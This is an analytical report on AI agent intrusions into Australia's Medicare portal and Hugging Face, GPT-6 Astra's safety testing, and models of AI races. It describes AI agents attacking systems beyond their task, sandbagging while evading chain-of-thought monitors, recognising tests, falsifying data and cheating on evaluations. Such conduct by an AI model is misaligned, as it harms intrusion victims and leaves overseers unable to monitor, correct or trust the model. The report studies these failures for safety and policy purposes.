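The delay in reporting the break-in caused more anger than the damage. According to documents released to parliament, set out in order in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the break-in happened in the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next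 afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the breach.

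### How long each party took to find out

The table counts days from the start of each intrusion.

| Intrusion | Who found out | Date | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, start date unpublished | Anthropic | mid-September 2025 | unknown |
| | The public | 13 November 2025 | unknown, but about two months after Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | by 16 July | at most 5 days |
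| | OpenAI, about its own role | 20 July | 9 days |
| | The public, about OpenAI's role | 21 July | 10 days |
| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | OpenAI | by 12 August | at most 54 days |
| | Services Australia, by email | 10 September | 83 days |
| | The prime minister's office | 19 September | 92 days |
| | The public | 24 September | 97 days |

Some reports count 84 days between the Medicare breach and the email because they date the breach to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.

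These figures probably make detection look quicker than it usually is, because the table can include only intrusions that someone noticed and made public. OpenAI might never have found the Medicare breach if its agents had not attacked a more alert victim three weeks later. ITPro calls the breach the latest in a string of incidents at OpenAI and other AI companies, and reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of unintended behaviour by its agents the week before.

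### What a provider sees and what a government sees

A provider, meaning a company that runs a model on its own computers for others to use, can see every request and answer, compare accounts, notice patterns and cut off users. Anthropic does this regularly. In September 2026 it published another report, *Countering misuse of AI*, and the malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 GTG-type labels under it.

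An AI provider can see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how people used Claude, so if a group divided its work between several companies' models, each company would see only part of it. A victim can see what an intruder does on its machines but may not know who sent it. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew what the agents had done and OpenAI had the records that showed whose they were, but neither could explain the attack until they compared passwords.

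A government usually has neither the provider's view nor the victim's unless it is the victim, and the Medicare case shows that even then it may notice nothing. It relies on what a provider or victim chooses to report. An incident channel between governments, like the one between Washington and Beijing, has the same limit, because officials can't share information that companies haven't given them.

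Companies have different incentives to report the two kinds of intrusion. Anthropic can present itself as vigilant when it exposes a foreign spy, whereas OpenAI invites an investigation when it reports that its own agents broke into a government website. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, but by then the victim had made the attack public and was investigating. In the Medicare case, where no outsider knew of the intrusion, OpenAI took at least 29 days after its discovery to send its email. These cases are too few to prove that publicity made OpenAI report sooner, but the difference is what one would expect if it did.

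After the breach, a rapid review in Australia made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report AI safety incidents within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The government accepted them all and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Disclosure is currently up to the companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

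Such a duty would have removed most of the 29 or more days OpenAI spent checking its facts, but not the weeks before that, when OpenAI itself did not know. A law to shorten those weeks would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, including during internal tests, and to stop them when certain alerts go off. A single email address that someone checks at all hours would also help, since the Australian government lost another nine days after the email arrived.

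### Open-weight models

All of this assumes that the provider can see how its model is used. With an open-weight model, the developer receives no requests and has no accounts to close, and nobody can recall the copies, so tests before publication are the developer's last chance to find a danger.

If GTG-1002 had used an open-weight model of the same ability, Anthropic would have seen nothing, and discovery would have depended on each of some 30 targets noticing an intruder. The Hugging Face case might also have ended differently. Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using an open-weight model or a provider's model with its safeguards defeated, and it got an answer because OpenAI had kept records. An attacker running an open-weight model would have no obligation to keep records and good reason to delete them.

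But open-weight models also help defenders, as Hugging Face's investigation of the attack shows. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers. Their safeguards blocked the work, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving its premises.

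Providers can meet part of this need by giving trusted defenders access to less restricted models, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack. But defenders would have to arrange this access in advance and would still be sending sensitive data to another company. A general ban on open-weight models would therefore make some defensive work harder. The case for controlling a particular model depends on how capable it is and whether publishing it would help attackers more than defenders.

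If open-weight models eventually match the ability of today's best closed models, monitoring by providers will protect against that level of ability only until then. In the meantime, defenders can fix the flaws that the closed models reveal. OpenAI expects hostile groups to deliberately use teams of agents like the ones that escaped its test.

The one remaining way for authorities to notice an attack is by its scale. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and running that many copies of a large model would take a great deal of computing power. A company that rents out chips could see that a customer was using thousands of them, though not necessarily what for. That would not reveal a state using its own data centres or a small group running a few agents slowly. Australia plans to make evaluation of open-weight models mandatory, but its law cannot stop a foreign developer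 from publishing one or an attacker abroad from using it.

### Contained failures or systemic vulnerability?

So far these failures have stayed contained. Spies got into a few organisations, agents took some data from one company, and an agent read files of little sensitivity on an old government website. No intrusion is known to have spread from its first victims to the institutions that depended on them. Whether the same weaknesses could produce a wider failure depends on what the agents can do, how soon someone notices and how closely the victims are connected.

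The two cases show a clear advance in capability. In 2025 Claude needed people to approve each stage of an attack and correct its mistakes. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and broke into a technology company without any human direction. This is good evidence that agents can carry out serious intrusions, but not that they can shut down a power grid or a payment system. Such attacks may require different knowledge, and other defences may prevent them.

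The record on detection is worse than the table suggests. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within five days, which is fast compared with the other cases, but the agents gained administrative access in less than 13 hours and would have had time to destroy data if they had set out to. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI did not stop the attack. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish, and OpenAI did not learn what had happened until eight days later.

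Nearly all of the 700 agents were copies of one model, and many faced the same kind of impossible task. A single flaw in training therefore showed up hundreds of times at once, a common-mode failure inside one company. OpenAI argues that customers are much safer, because the instructions and controls in its products can reduce a model's tendency to attack outside systems by more than a hundredfold. But if customers set agents such tasks a hundred times as often as OpenAI did, there would be about as many incidents as before, spread across many institutions.

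Evidence that the damage could spread is thinner. Many developers build on what Hugging Face hosts, so a corrupted model or software package there could reach organisations that had never dealt with OpenAI. One agent altered a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never became part of the company's software. Hugging Face checked the packages it distributes and found them clean. Poisoning other people's software would not have helped the agents, which were looking for clues about a test score, but an attacker with the same access and a different aim would have had a reason to try it.

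## The GPT-6 Astra safety assessment and the limits of testing a model

The Hugging Face attack surprised OpenAI, although the agents were its own. Better testing might have given some warning, and the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a good case for judging how much testing can establish. OpenAI published a long account of its own tests and gave several outside groups access before the release, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A foreign inspector would probably get less access than these groups did, and would struggle to certify anything they could not.

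### What OpenAI found before the release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its internal rules for dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

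OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, but offered no ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. That copy of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack. OpenAI also reports that Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. The security company Irregular ran separate tests on current software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model improved substantially on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the most difficult group.

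OpenAI also concluded that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, but was harder to monitor.

### Why Astra is harder to monitor

Investigators could later work out the aims of OpenAI's agents in July because the agents had written down much of what they were doing. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can tell from a model's intermediate text what the model is doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares a monitor that saw only the chain of thought, one that saw only actions and outputs, and one that saw everything.

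They first ran tests in which nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. The monitor that read only the chain of thought and the monitor that saw everything both generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing at all. Most of the gap disappeared when Astra wrote at length. The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on the older model, although in one test this was because Astra concealed stolen figures more clumsily.

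In other tests the researchers told Astra to evade the monitor, or told it that a monitor was there. They also measured how well it could follow arbitrary rules about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lower case. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the rules 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. A chain of thought that a model can control is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

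The most worrying result concerns "sandbagging", or doing badly on a test on purpose. When told to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their scores from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When the models were also told to avoid detection, the chain-of-thought monitor caught Astra on fewer than 11 per cent of the questions it had deliberately failed, but caught GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly all of them. OpenAI concedes that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model sandbagged and tried to hide it.

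Other results were better. In a sabotage test, a specialised monitor with access to the full record caught nearly every attempt. Astra also failed to do long calculations in secret, which suggests it cannot yet hide a complicated plan inside innocent-looking text.

OpenAI stresses that its findings are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. This caveat is fair for deliberate evasion, but monitorability also fell in tests without that instruction. In one experiment, Astra wrote much less after researchers merely mentioned that a monitor would read its chain of thought.

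AISI was also concerned about how much Astra can work out without writing any intermediate text. It estimated that, working this way, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a maths problem that takes a human 30.9 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the increase is real, Astra can do much more reasoning than Sol without producing text that a monitor could check.

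Some of the public argument has been about Astra's "looped" network, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought, but it hasn't established what did. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

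### Tests that rank the same models differently

After the July attack, OpenAI built a test based on what had gone wrong. It gave models some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and planted a poorly protected service nearby that held the answer but was outside the scope of the task. A well-behaved model should leave the service alone, however often it fails at the task.

In a similar test, AISI put models in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, were switched off, and nothing in the simulation could reach a live system. Astra sometimes went outside the exercise and carried out a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people would install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told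 not to* (2026) gives the rates AISI published on 28 September. The table lists them with three results from the system card.

| Test | Evaluator | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted service | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack outside the task | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research project | Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |
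| Did something seriously objectionable in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.063% | 0.135% |

Astra looks safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in three of these tests and much more dangerous in the fourth. All four results may be correct. Astra could have learned to leave a planted service alone without learning to leave other people's software alone. OpenAI warns that a score of zero on its test is weak evidence about how the model behaves in other situations.

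Small changes to a test can also change its results substantially. In the AISI results that OpenAI printed in the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI published a much higher rate, 29.2 per cent, later that month, so the result evidently depends on how the evaluator sets up or scores the test. Astra also asked for permission in 81 per cent of runs, which the older models never did, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

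Some simple statistics show what a clean record can establish. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs. The highest underlying rate *p* that would still produce such a record 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

which makes *p* roughly 3/*n*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran its simulated research project 20,000 times with instructions that explained what harm false data would do. Astra falsified nothing, so the formula gives an upper limit of 0.015 per cent. In another 10,000 runs without that explanation, Astra falsified data 17 times, a rate about eleven times higher than the limit. The formula is sound, but it holds only for situations like the ones in the test. Users will put a general-purpose model into situations that no evaluator has imagined, and more runs of the same test do not help with those.

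Astra's rate of serious flags in the replayed coding tasks was low, but at that rate a company running a million such tasks a day would still get more than 600 serious flags.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than usual. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at maximum effort. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

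OpenAI tried to get round the problem by replaying more than 54,000 real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of these replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original records. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model mentioned being tested, Astra still received 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence that the improvement is real, but OpenAI can exclude only the cases where a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less than its predecessors.

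Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered in its chain of thought whether AISI's environment was fake, and sometimes pointed to real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody would get hurt, the 29.2 per cent figure is much less alarming. AISI could not rule this out, but noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

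Evaluators can make a test realistic by using the real internet, as AISI has done. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to learn what they can do. During one routine test, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. Evaluators therefore have to choose between a simulation that may not convince the model and a realistic test that may hurt somebody.

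### What a score can prove

Scores also depend on scoring rules that the headline figure does not show. One of OpenAI's biology tests has a warning threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63.3 per cent, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90 per cent, above the threshold.

Cheating creates a similar problem. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it examined had tried to cheat in its cyber tests, and The Decoder gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6 per cent. Counting a cheat as a success overstates how well the model does the intended task, while counting it as a failure may hide the ability to get round obstacles that caused the trouble at Hugging Face.

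Two of OpenAI's own tests differ on whether a model must use the intended flaw. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another it recalled from training, which earned full credit under the rules. On ExploitGym, a solution counts only if it uses the intended flaw. Both rules are reasonable, but ExploitBench measures whether a model can break in by any means, while ExploitGym measures whether it can solve a particular problem.

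Tests are much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

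The models succeeded under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test still showed that these models can break into a network of this kind.

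Failing at a task proves far less about a model's abilities than succeeding does, because the model might have succeeded with more time or better tools, or it might have deliberately underperformed. OpenAI decided that Astra was below the Critical level for biological weapons and below the lower "High" level for improving AI systems. There is no sign that Astra held back in the tests behind those decisions. But OpenAI has admitted that it probably could not tell, so the decisions rest partly on trusting that Astra did not.

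### What interpretability could add

When a model deliberately gives a wrong answer, its internal activity should differ from when it doesn't know the right one. Interpretability researchers try to find such differences, and OpenAI is investigating monitors that would read this activity instead of the model's written reasoning. These monitors could be useful even without a full explanation of the network, but they would need testing against known cases of sandbagging and might still miss new ones.

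Finding information inside a model also does not show what the model will do with it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a clinical AI system in which researchers detected signs of a hazard in the model's internal representations 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on them. An inspector who looked only at the internals would have thought the system much safer than it was. The paper also cites tests in which ordinary prompting and further training steered models better than a leading interpretability method did.

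Interpretability can therefore provide evidence for or against a claim about a model, but it cannot yet prove that a model has no harmful tendency. To prove that, researchers would need to know they had found every relevant mechanism, and they have no agreed way to check this.

### Explanation or performance

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this as a serious obstacle to treaties, because arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, but no comparable instrument can detect that an AI model will do harm.

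Konrad and colleagues think that approval should not depend on explaining a model's internals at all. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of what happens in the surgeon's brain. It relies on exams, supervised practice, records of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence. They would approve an AI system in a similar way, for a particular use, and only if all six of these conditions hold:

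- The approval covers a defined domain.
- Someone independent can check the system's outputs.
- Someone monitors the system after release.
- A named party is responsible for it.
- The people it affects can appeal.
- There is a procedure for withdrawing approval.

Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the lowest score decides the outcome, so excellent monitoring cannot make up for having no way to appeal. Approval applies to a particular use because a model's ability varies widely between similar tasks. In one experiment, management consultants did better with AI on many tasks, but on one complex task, those using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it.

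This argument is persuasive for systems like those that read X-rays, where doctors can compare the answers with what later happens to patients. But existing practice falls well short of the standard. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States. Only 9 per cent of the documents included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

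The comparison with surgeons is weaker for a model like Astra. Customers can ask it to do almost anything, so its use has no defined domain. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, whereas different surgeons make different mistakes. Performance tests are also less reliable if a model recognises them. Konrad and colleagues accept this and recommend using several kinds of evaluator and publishing their disagreements. That would have helped with Astra, where AISI found a danger that OpenAI's tests had missed, but all the evaluators would still be testing a model that might recognise the tests.

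Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different decision in mind. A regulator that approves a medical device can watch how it performs and withdraw it if it does badly. A state worried about a rival's military AI cannot wait for the results, and the rival is very unlikely to let it watch. Konrad and colleagues offer a sensible approach for the regulator, but Fujimoto and Benz are right that the state has no equivalent yet of the neutron detector. States could still make promises that are easier to check, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, even if they cannot verify that the model is safe.

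### Safety cases

A safety case can combine such different kinds of evidence. AISI defines it as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular setting. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can look for the weakest step.

For Astra, the main claim might be that the version OpenAI sells will not cause severe harm through cyberattacks. OpenAI identifies two ways this could be false: criminals or spies could misuse the model, or the model could act without authorisation. The developer of a weaker model could answer both by arguing that the model isn't capable of a serious attack, and AISI published a template for that argument in 2024. OpenAI can't make that argument for Astra because of the model's Critical designation.

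OpenAI must then argue that its safeguards will stop misuse, with evidence such as testers' attempts to get past them. For unauthorised action, it relies mainly on Astra's good behaviour and treats monitoring as an extra layer. This argument is weak where it infers good behaviour in use from good behaviour in tests, because AISI's simulations are evidence against that inference and evaluation awareness makes the favourable results harder to trust. Monitoring strengthens the argument when the unauthorised act is conspicuous, such as attacking a server, because the act appears in the record of what the model did. It helps much less with sandbagging, where the only visible act is a wrong answer.

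A safety case would not supply the missing evidence, and a developer could write a persuasive one that glossed over the gaps. But the developer would at least have to make some vague commitments precise. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond "a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well, but the system card does not give the limit. A reviewer could ask for a number and for the test that would show when a model had crossed it.

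A safety case would also apply only to the version and safeguards that the evaluators examined. When AISI published its Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that customers received the model with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A foreign government that relied on a safety case would therefore need proof of which model was running and with which safeguards, which tests of the model's behaviour cannot provide.

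## Hidden submarines and AI races: when rivals' ignorance reduces danger

In the cases so far, opacity did harm because people who could have stepped in did not know what was happening. But between hostile states, ignorance is sometimes safer than knowledge. A government that knew the position of every enemy nuclear weapon might be tempted to destroy them all in a surprise attack, and an enemy that feared this might fire first. Similarly, in some models of a race to build advanced AI, rivals take more risks when they can see that the race is close.

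### Why hidden submarines deter a first strike

A nuclear attack makes little sense if the victim can still retaliate, so an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the victim's weapons at the start. Missile submarines make this very difficult because sea water hides them from radar and satellites. Because the submarines would survive an attack, a president warned of incoming missiles also does not have to decide within minutes whether the warning is real.

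Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making nuclear weapons harder to hide and protect. Their summary for policymakers, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security), puts a US submarine warhead's chance of destroying a reinforced missile silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. Suppose an attacker fires three warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. On average, about 151 silos would survive at the 1985 rate but only 0.2 at the 2017 rate, at which the attacker would probably destroy them all. A real attacker could not be so confident, because a shared fault might make many warheads miss together.

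If silos no longer protect missiles, states depend more on hiding them, and Lieber and Press think hiding is also getting harder. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process the data they collect much faster.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* explains that the US Navy listened for Soviet submarines, partly through a network of underwater sensors. This advantage began to shrink in the mid-1970s, after John Walker's spy ring told the Soviet Union how easy its submarines were to hear.

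The United States did not attack during those years, which suggests that exposed submarines do not lead directly to war. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so sinking its submarines would not have prevented retaliation. It also seems not to have known how exposed its submarines were, so it had no reason to consider launching their missiles early. The danger would be greater for a small nuclear power that relied mainly on submarines and learned that its enemy could track them.

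Critics doubt that such a change is under way. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for thinking US missile submarines vulnerable. Carr and MacDonald of MIT wrote in a letter that improvements in many technologies do not amount to a new era. These objections are stronger for submarines than for silos, because general improvements in sensors do not show that anyone can find a quiet submarine in deep water. AI might eventually change this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes a "transparent ocean" among the possible AI breakthroughs that could undermine nuclear deterrence.

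### When doubt about weapons can deter

A submarine fleet deters rivals who know that it exists but not where it is. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, ask if a state could also benefit from hiding whether it has weapons at all. In their model, a big power decides whether to attack a small one. The small power can pay to try to develop advanced weapons, and can refuse to let inspectors see whether it succeeded.

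The important case is an opportunistic big power, which would attack an unarmed state but not an armed one. If inspections always reveal the truth, a small power without weapons is in danger, so it has a strong reason to acquire them. If it can refuse inspections, the big power has to guess. Suppose that attacking an unarmed state would gain the big power 2, while attacking an armed one would cost it 8. If *p* is the chance that the small power is armed, an attack pays only when

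2(1 − *p*) > 8*p*,

which means when *p* is below 20 per cent. A one-in-four chance of weapons would therefore deter this opponent as well as a certainty would. The small power can arm less often and still be fairly safe, and the big power faces fewer weapons.

This benefit depends on how much weapons cost:

- If they are very expensive, the small power will not build them even when inspections would expose its weakness, so inspections are better.
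- If they are cheap, it will probably build them anyway, and ambiguity mostly deprives the big power of useful information.
- Between these extremes, ambiguity can leave the big power better off whatever its intentions.

An armed state must also have a reason not to show its weapons. In the model, showing them could provoke an attack by the big power, which fears that a "crazy" leader might share them with terrorists and may conclude that it faces one. Without that fear, armed states would invite inspectors to prove their strength, and any refusal would reveal weakness. Baliga and Sjöström assume that inspections are cheap and never wrong, so the advantage of ambiguity in the model does not depend on inspectors making mistakes.

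They also consider a case in which the big power can ask for inspections. Only opportunists, who would attack if they found weakness, have a use for the information, because doves would never attack and hawks would attack anyway. A demand for inspections therefore suggests that the big power may be an opportunist, which makes the small power more likely to arm. A milder message reassures the small power only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

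Baliga and Sjöström's examples show mixed results for deterrence through doubt. Israel has neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, which may deter enemies without provoking sanctions or a regional arms race. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove other countries' doubts because he thought certainty would encourage an attack. A US-led coalition invaded in 2003 anyway. Doubt can fail to deter, especially when an opponent fears the weapons more than a war.

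The model fits AI poorly in one respect. A state that keeps its rivals guessing about whether it has nuclear weapons can save the cost of building them. But advanced AI has large commercial uses, so a state would want it even if doubt were enough to deter every enemy. Ambiguity is less likely to replace building AI than building nuclear weapons.

### A race in which the least careful team can win

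Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider teams that can build AI faster by neglecting safety. They use these quantities:

- *x* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level that the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
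- *x* − *s* is the team's score, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to both. With two teams, one team's expected payoff is

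P(it wins) × *s* + P(its rival wins) × (1 − *e*) × *s*′,

where *s*′ is the rival's safety level.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, µ is 2 and *e* is 1. Because enmity is at its maximum, the second part of the payoff is zero and each team cares only about its own success.

Suppose first that each team knows only its own capability. In equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing its plan, each sets its safety to half its capability. If the stronger team's rival follows this rule, the rival's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the stronger team wins with probability 1.2 − *s* if it chooses safety *s*. Its expected payoff, *s*(1.2 − *s*), is highest when *s* is 0.6. The weaker team chooses a safety of 0.5 and loses, scoring 0.5 to the stronger team's 0.6. Because the winner's safety is 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

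Now suppose each team also knows the other's capability. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.6, the weaker one could choose slightly less than 0.4 and win. The stronger team would then have to reduce its safety, and this would continue until its level reached 0.2. At that point the weaker team could overtake only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain and gain it nothing. The stronger team still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 80 per cent.

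Knowledge reduces danger, however, when the teams' capabilities are far apart. If the weaker team's capability is only 0.2, the stronger team can see that nobody can catch it and choose complete safety.

| Capabilities | Chance of disaster, private information | Chance of disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all possible capabilities | 33% | 42% |

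If the teams did not know even their own capabilities, both would choose complete safety in this example, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead expects little benefit from cutting corners.

Whether secrecy reduces risk depends on the model's settings. When µ and *e* are both 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average risk of 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information, so openness is safer. With the original settings but five teams instead of two, both figures are about 67 per cent. Secrecy therefore lowers the average risk most in a race between a few bitter rivals, though it does not make every such race safer.

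### How luck changes the result

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this by making the chance that the leader wins

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* measures how "decisive" the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 73 per cent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* becomes very large, the chance approaches 100 per cent, as in the earlier model.

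When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to help a team win. Rivals who know they are close then become much more careful, because a small lead no longer settles the race. Under private information, a weak team still takes risks because it fears it may be far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with high enmity, using a parameter *m* that is higher when luck matters less. They found that public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6 and safer when it was below.

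They advise sharing information about capabilities early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and being more careful about disclosure near the end. This advice is hard to follow because nobody can measure *m* for AI and rivals may disagree about how near the end is. A government also cannot take back what it disclosed earlier.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and began a rapid build-up, but by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had only four. Honest disclosure might have prevented this race. By contrast, the United States hurried to catch up after the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik showed that it was narrowly behind. These examples clarify the theory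 but do little to test it. The missile build-up, for instance, was partly a race for numbers, whereas the model is about neglecting safety to finish first.

Both models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter as well, the overall risk rose whether information was public or private. This assumption is probably more realistic for AI, because a developer in second place also trains and releases powerful systems.

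### Why secrecy may still make a race worse

The models treat the race as a single contest in which the teams cannot negotiate. In a longer race, two rivals might agree to slow down, and each would need to know whether the other was keeping its promise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A government that wants an agreement to slow down therefore has more reason to favour openness than one that has given up on agreement.

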